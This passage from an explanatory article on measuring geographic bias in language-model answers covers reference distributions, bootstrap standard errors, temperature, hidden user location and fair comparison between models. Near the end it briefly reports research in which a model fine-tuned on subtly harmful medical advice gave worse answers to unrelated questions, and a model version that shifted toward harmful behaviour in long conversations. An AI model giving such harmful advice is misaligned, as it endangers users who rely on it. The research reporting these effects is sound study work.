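| Recommendations in the traveller's own country | 22.8% | 34.6% |

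DeepSeek recommended slightly more places outside the rankings. The city figures cover only 1,020 valid recommendations from ChatGPT and 1,050 from DeepSeek, less than a third of each model's maximum.

A ranking gives the order of cities but not their shares, so it is unclear whether 50% is too many listed cities or too few. If all 193 countries got equal shares, the top 30 would get 16% of recommendations, but ChatGPT gave them about 70%. If shares should instead match actual trips, the right figure could be higher or lower than 70%, and calculating it would require visitor numbers. Andreev and colleagues also acknowledge that the rankings reflect Western travel infrastructure.

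An unbiased distribution could be defined as the one most relevant to the user. The case for this standard is strong, because relevance is what users care about most. But relevance is hard to observe. For American travellers, 4% of ChatGPT's recommendations were in the United States, against 59% of DeepSeek's, and either could be good advice, depending on whether the user wants a holiday abroad. Stereotyped recommendations can also be defended as relevant. For Indian travellers, 93% of ChatGPT's recommendations were in India, while for French travellers only 4% were in France. This may reflect real travel habits, or an assumption that Indians don't go abroad.

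The same problem arises with gender. The researchers compared the countries recommended to female, male and non-binary travellers with the same origin and interest, using a KL divergence that combines both directions. The divergence between recommendations for women and men was 1.26 for ChatGPT and 1.47 for DeepSeek. The divergence between recommendations for women and non-binary travellers was 4.87 for ChatGPT and 8.77 for DeepSeek.

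I don't put much weight on the size of these numbers. Each comparison involves only three travellers and at most 45 recommendations per gender. Many countries must therefore appear for one gender but not another, which makes the divergence depend on the constant added to avoid infinite values. The study describes this constant only as small. Still, the constant alone is unlikely to explain the larger gap for non-binary travellers, because the other comparisons used the same method and number of travellers.

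Whether that gap is bias depends on the standard. For non-binary travellers, both models tended to recommend countries that are more accepting of LGBTI people, with correlations of 0.37 for ChatGPT and 0.42 for DeepSeek. This is bias if recommendations should be identical for every gender, but many non-binary travellers would probably consider it useful advice.

### Human writing on the same prompt

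Another option is to ask people the same question and use their answers as the reference. This accounts for real differences in how prominent places are and needs no theory of fairness, but it is difficult to choose which people to ask.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, eight times per category, and compared the answers in 20 of the categories with older surveys of people. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20. Country was one of the two exceptions. In the human survey, 66% of people named the United States first, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and mostly spread their choices across Japan, France and Canada.

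By this standard, model B's 62% for the United States is almost exactly right, and the real models under-represent the United States by a factor of about 270. But the survey respondents were American undergraduates around 2004, who were naming their own country. Students in Lagos would presumably have named Nigeria. The procedures also differed, since the students listed as many countries as they could and only their first answer counted.

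The result also casts some doubt on a general American default. Models almost never chose the United States when simply asked to name a country, although in LocQA they often assumed it when they needed a country to answer a factual question.

Yang, Wenger and So offer a better design for a human baseline in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026). They gave five small open models three tasks, including writing Harry Potter fan fiction. A program converted each text into a point in space, with texts of similar content close together. A human passage counted as covered if at least one model passage was within a set distance of it.

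The models' stories covered 47% of the human passages on average. A second human sample of the same size covered 89%, which is a fairer benchmark than 100% because no sample of writers covers everything that other writers produce. The models therefore reached 53% of the human level, though this proportion ranged from 36% with a strict choice of distance to 70% with a loose one.

Part of the difference was in the places mentioned. For one model examined more closely, the human passages it covered were 20 percentage points more likely to mention a setting from the books, such as Hogwarts or Diagon Alley, than those it missed. However, the human texts were published stories, not responses to the prompt, and this mismatch may explain some of the gap.

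An auditor of place mentions could use a second human sample as a baseline. If two equal-sized groups of people write stories on the same prompt, the divergence between their place counts shows how much difference to expect between people. The auditor can then check whether the model's counts diverge from the first group's more than the second group's counts do.

Human material can have its own geographic bias. Liu and colleagues report that 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs used to train image models, came from the United States, and about 1% from China. If such a collection were the reference, a model with the same skew would count as unbiased. Yang and colleagues say that broader coverage of human writing isn't automatically desirable, and leave it to researchers and the communities concerned to judge whether it is.

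### Can any standard be neutral?

All these standards involve a value judgement. A standard based on population gives each person equal weight, equal shares give each state equal weight, and a standard based on supply keeps existing inequalities. Janowicz and colleagues ask who decides what to correct in a model, and by how much. An image generator that shows equal numbers of male and female company leaders departs from current statistics, while one that follows the statistics repeats an existing inequality. Corrections can also go badly wrong, as when Google's Gemini depicted Black and female Nazi soldiers.

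They add that what counts as appropriate varies from place to place. Google Maps draws some borders differently depending on where the user is, and no single description of Kashmir would satisfy readers in both India and Pakistan. If people disagree about the right answer, no reference distribution can be neutral between them.

I think this argument is correct, but it doesn't make measurement pointless. Liu and colleagues reply that bias can be quantified as long as a distribution can represent people's expectations, goals or norms. Once an auditor states a reference distribution, readers can check whether the model matches it, or repeat the calculation from the raw counts with a reference they prefer. The choice of reference doesn't affect the verdict on university advice, where the United States and the United Kingdom are over-represented by all three standards in the table above. It does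 matter in LocQA, where the auditor should report that small countries get less than an equal share but probably more than their share of the population.

The reply fails where nobody can estimate the reference distribution. Janowicz and colleagues concede that the locally appropriate answers may be unknown for rare questions and for regions with little data, and the percentages in their pseudoephedrine example are hypothetical. An auditor could also try several reference distributions and publish only the one that gives the desired result, so it is better to choose one before collecting the responses.

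Andreev and colleagues propose making such a choice publicly. A model would list about twenty destinations, and a scoring system run by a body such as UN Tourism would pick five, using published weights that could include quotas for under-represented regions. The weights would be no more neutral than any other standard, but destinations that were not picked could see why and argue for different weights.

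## When is a difference between two models real?

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so every score in an audit is an estimate from one sample of answers. The standard error of a score is how much it typically varies between samples. If two models' scores differ by no more than the standard error of that difference, chance could easily explain the gap.

One way to see the noise is to compare a model with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Two independent samples from the same model should not differ, so any gap between them is noise. A gap between two different models has to be clearly larger than this noise to count as real.

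### Mentions in the same response

The textbook formulas for standard errors assume independent observations, but a story set in Paris may name Paris ten times. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) shows how misleading this assumption can be. In a collection of British fiction, the name Matilda occurs 408 times in texts by men and 169 times in texts by women. A chi-squared test, which treats every word as an independent draw, gives a p-value below 0.0001, which suggests that men use the name more. But all 408 uses by men come from a single text, and only five of the 409 texts in the collection contain the name. Resampling whole texts instead of words gives a p-value of 0.78.

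Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives a formula for the size of this effect. If each response has *m* mentions, and mentions in the same response have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a share is about

1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

times what it would be with independent mentions. With ten mentions per response and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 100 mentions are worth only 27 independent ones.

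The correlation can also be negative. If a model returns the same list of ten countries every time, each country has a tenth of the mentions in every response. Then ρ is −1/9 and the factor is zero, because another sample would give the same shares.

In real evaluations, the effect of grouping can be large or small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors for a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The correct figure was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 from the formula that ignores the grouping. On another reading test, the correct figure was only 10% higher. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compared models' research ideas, allowing for related comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking.

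### Resampling whole responses

A bootstrap gives standard errors for measures such as entropy without assuming that mentions are independent. Suppose an auditor has 100 responses from a model. A program draws 100 of them at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It keeps each response whole, including any that name no place, and calculates the scores from a new frequency table. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of each score is its standard error. To compare two models, the program resamples both and records the difference in each score every time.

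For diversity measures, resampling adds a second small-sample error to the one already in the table. If each of model B's mentions comes from a separate response, the average entropy of the resamples is 1.67, below the 1.78 in B's table. Auditors often take the middle 95% of the resampled scores as a confidence interval, but here that interval would be too low.

It is better to use the resamples only for the standard error, and to centre the interval on the score from the original table, with the small-sample correction applied if the score is entropy. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) also uses its resamples only to measure uncertainty.

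Resampling responses shows how much a score would vary if the auditor sent the same prompts again, but not how much it would vary with other prompts. Even a tiny change in wording can change the responses a lot. In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, Janowicz, Mai and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-5.1 two versions of one request, 200 times each. The model answered "Name a country, please" with "Japan" 168 times and "Please name a country" with "Canada" 104 times.

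No third country appeared at that temperature, so the remaining answers must have been Canada for the first version and Japan for the second. The distinct count is therefore 2 for both, but *H*/ln *S* is 0.63 for the first and 1.00 for the second. The standard error of Japan's 84% share is under 3 percentage points, which is accurate for that prompt but doesn't help predict Japan's share under the other one.

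To support a claim about prompts in general, the program should also draw prompts at random. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* used 100 prompts with 100 responses each and kept all the responses to a prompt together in every resample. Another option, the hierarchical bootstrap, draws prompts first and then draws responses within each chosen prompt.

Anglin compared the two methods in simulations with several texts per person, a structure equivalent to several responses per prompt. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time with the first method and 94.7% with the hierarchical method. With only about three texts per person, the hierarchical intervals tended to be wider than necessary.

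Neither method works well with only a few prompts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used three or four sentence templates per experiment, and warns that intervals from resampling them rest on very few groups. With three prompts, one resample in nine is a single prompt drawn three times. An auditor with so few prompts should report each one separately and make no claim about prompts in general.

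### Is model B really more diverse than model A?

Suppose each mention by models A and B comes from a separate response, so the mentions are independent. B's entropy is 1.783 and A's is 1.609, a difference of 0.174.

Entropy is the average surprise of a mention, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the surprise divided by √*n*. Miao and Yu (2024), in *Some asymptotic behaviors for the plug-in estimator of entropy*, trace this result to the statistician Basharin. In model B, 62% of the mentions have a surprise of 0.478 and 38% have a surprise of 3.912. The standard deviation is

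(3.912 − 0.478) × √(0.62 × 0.38) = 1.667

With 100 mentions, the standard error is 1.667/10 = 0.167.

The formula doesn't apply to A, because all its mentions have the same surprise, so the standard deviation is zero. The entropy of a sample from A still varies by about 0.014, since few samples contain each country exactly 20 times.

To get the standard error of the difference, we square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root. B's error is so much larger than A's that the result is still 0.167. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.15 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with A being the more diverse model. The small-sample correction raises the difference to 0.25, but that is only 1.5 standard errors.

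| | Model A | Model B | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, *H* | 1.609 | 1.783 | 0.174 | 0.167 |
| *H*/ln 193 | 0.306 | 0.339 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| *H*/ln *S* | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Share of the United States | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Dividing by ln 193 shrinks the difference and its error by the same factor, so B's small lead on that scale is not established either. B's effective number is 5.9, and its interval, about 4.3 to 8.2, includes A's 5. But A's greater evenness and B's bias toward the United States are both about seven standard errors from zero.

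The gap in distinct counts, 5 countries for A and 20 for B, is also clear. The sample may have missed a few of A's countries, but if those countries together made up more than 3% of A's mentions, there is a probability of over 95% that at least one would have appeared in 100 mentions. In B, the nineteen countries other than the United States make up 38% of the mentions.

A larger sample could settle the question about entropy. With about 350 mentions from each model, a difference of 0.174 would just reach statistical significance. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the auditor would need about 720 mentions from each model, and more if the mentions came in correlated groups.

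Some differences between models are too large to be noise. In *Geography According to ChatGPT*, GPT-4.1 named Brazil in 190 of 200 answers and GPT-5 named it in 4, a gap of 93 percentage points with a standard error of about 2. Small gaps in a long ranking should be read with more caution. If ten models were equally diverse, testing all 45 pairs at the 5% level would still produce about two significant differences on average.

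### Temperature

A statistically clear difference may still come from the settings, most obviously temperature, rather than from the models. Sampling at temperature *T* raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A low temperature therefore makes a likely answer even more likely.

The table applies this to model B, assuming that its usual shares are those at temperature 1 and that each country's name counts as a single word.

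| Temperature | Share of the United States | Effective number of countries | Expected distinct count in 100 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 5.9 | 17.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 13.2 | 19.4 |

Model A's effective number stays at 5 because equal probabilities remain equal at any temperature. Model B is therefore more diverse than A at a temperature of 1, but much less diverse at 0.7. At 0.5, B even has the lower distinct count.

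In *Golden Gate Bridge, as Always?* (2026), Liu, Janowicz and four co-authors asked 11 models for examples of 297 kinds of places. *Geography According to ChatGPT* reports that all 11 consistently named the San Diego Zoo as a zoo, ten named the Everglades as a wetland, and eight mostly named Paris as a city. Liu and colleagues report that the order-1 effective number typically rose with temperature across all 297 categories and ten models. Raising the temperature could therefore widen the range of places, but they warn that it may also make answers less accurate.

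GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of three OpenAI models compared across temperatures, gave more varied answers than its successors. Liu and colleagues conclude from this and similar studies that current training methods are likely to produce less geographically diverse models. This conclusion is hard to extend to today's models because the text models in these comparisons are all old. Also, in the restaurant audit by Chen and colleagues, the newer models named more venues than the older ones.

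Comparing models over a range of temperatures, as this study did, is safer than choosing one temperature. If one model's effective number is higher at every setting, the choice of temperature can't change the ranking. *Geography According to ChatGPT* also suggests measuring the strength of a default by how high the temperature must be before other answers reach a set frequency. For example, as the temperature rises, Schönbrunn in Vienna and the Prospect Park Zoo in New York start to replace the San Diego Zoo in some answers.

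Lowering the temperature can make scores more repeatable, but it also changes the model's behaviour, so Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature. In the table above, model B's answers at 0.5 are very repeatable because almost all of them are "United States".

### A user's hidden location

Chat services can add hidden information to a prompt, including the user's country. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, tested how this affects answers to questions unrelated to location, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They paired each of 100 questions with each of 193 countries, giving 19,300 prompts per condition, and counted the responses that named the user's country.

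The country appeared in a short user profile before the question, in the system prompt (the instructions a service gives the model before the conversation), or in both. Llama 3.1-8B named the country in 0.04% of responses when given no location and in 31.7% when given the location in both places.

| Model | Country in the system prompt | Country in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.6% | 31.7% |
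| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 11.1% |

Giving the location twice didn't always have the largest effect. Claude's highest rate, 16.0%, came with the location in the profile alone. GPT-5-nano's rate was slightly lower with the location in both the profile and the system prompt than in the system prompt alone, though the figure for both comes from only 5,363 responses.

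The paper describes Llama's increase as 793-fold, but the baseline is only eight responses. Even if those eight were independent, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,800. The rise from almost zero to nearly a third is not in doubt.

The rates depend on the method. The program searched the first 500 characters of each response for the country's name or any word in that name longer than three letters. It therefore missed later mentions and cities such as Bishkek, but could count the word "south" as a mention of the country for a user in South Africa. The near-zero baseline suggests that such false matches were rare. One version of the system prompt also included the instruction to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged the model to name a place.

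A hidden location can make an audit's scores look much better or much worse. Suppose the only country a model ever names is the user's own. An auditor who tests it from France would find a distinct count of one. An auditor who pools responses for users in all 193 countries would find a distinct count of 193 and almost perfect evenness, although no user ever reads about a foreign country. An audit needs a separate table for each user location, as it does for each prompt.

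Col and Chan also tried a profile with the location "Unknown". They report rates of 0.48% to 2.86% for Llama, up to 72 times the baseline, and conclude that the profile format alone makes the model more likely to mention places. The appendix undermines this conclusion because it shows that the program counted the word "Unknown" in this condition, whereas the baseline counts country names. Matches such as "in the kingdom of Unknown" show that the model sometimes treats the placeholder as a place name. To test the profile format, the researchers would have to count real places both with the "Unknown" profile and without any profile.

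### What to hold equal

A fair comparison of two models keeps the following conditions the same for both.

| Condition | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Moving the word "please" can change the most frequent country |
| Language | A prompt in French may bring out more French-speaking countries |
| Number of responses | The larger sample tends to have more distinct places |
| Temperature | The less random model looks less diverse |
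| System prompt and user location | One model may name the user's country and the other not |
| Search access | One model's answers depend on the web pages it finds |
| Date and model version | The provider may have changed the model |

If one model gives longer answers, the auditor should also compare the distinct counts after rarefaction.

Providers can update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An auditor should therefore use a dated version where one exists and query both models over the same days.

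Reasoning, the text that some models generate before they answer, also belongs on the list. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to unrelated questions hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. The experiment didn't involve places, but it shows that the same model can behave quite differently with reasoning on or off.

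Using the same prompts for both models has a statistical advantage as well. The auditor can calculate the difference in entropy for each prompt and then average the differences, so that prompts which produce varied answers from every model no longer add noise. Miller recommends this kind of pairing. If two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, it halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of only a third, but the formula beside it gives a half.)

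The Vienna image audit, *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, reports most of these conditions: the exact prompt, the absence of a system prompt, the number of sessions, and dated versions for two of the six models. It left the other settings at their defaults, which may differ between models and change over time, so recording the actual values is safer.

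An auditor who wants to know what users of two chat services see should keep each service's own system prompt, search and temperature settings rather than equalise them. The auditor can then attribute any difference to the services as a whole, but not to the models alone.
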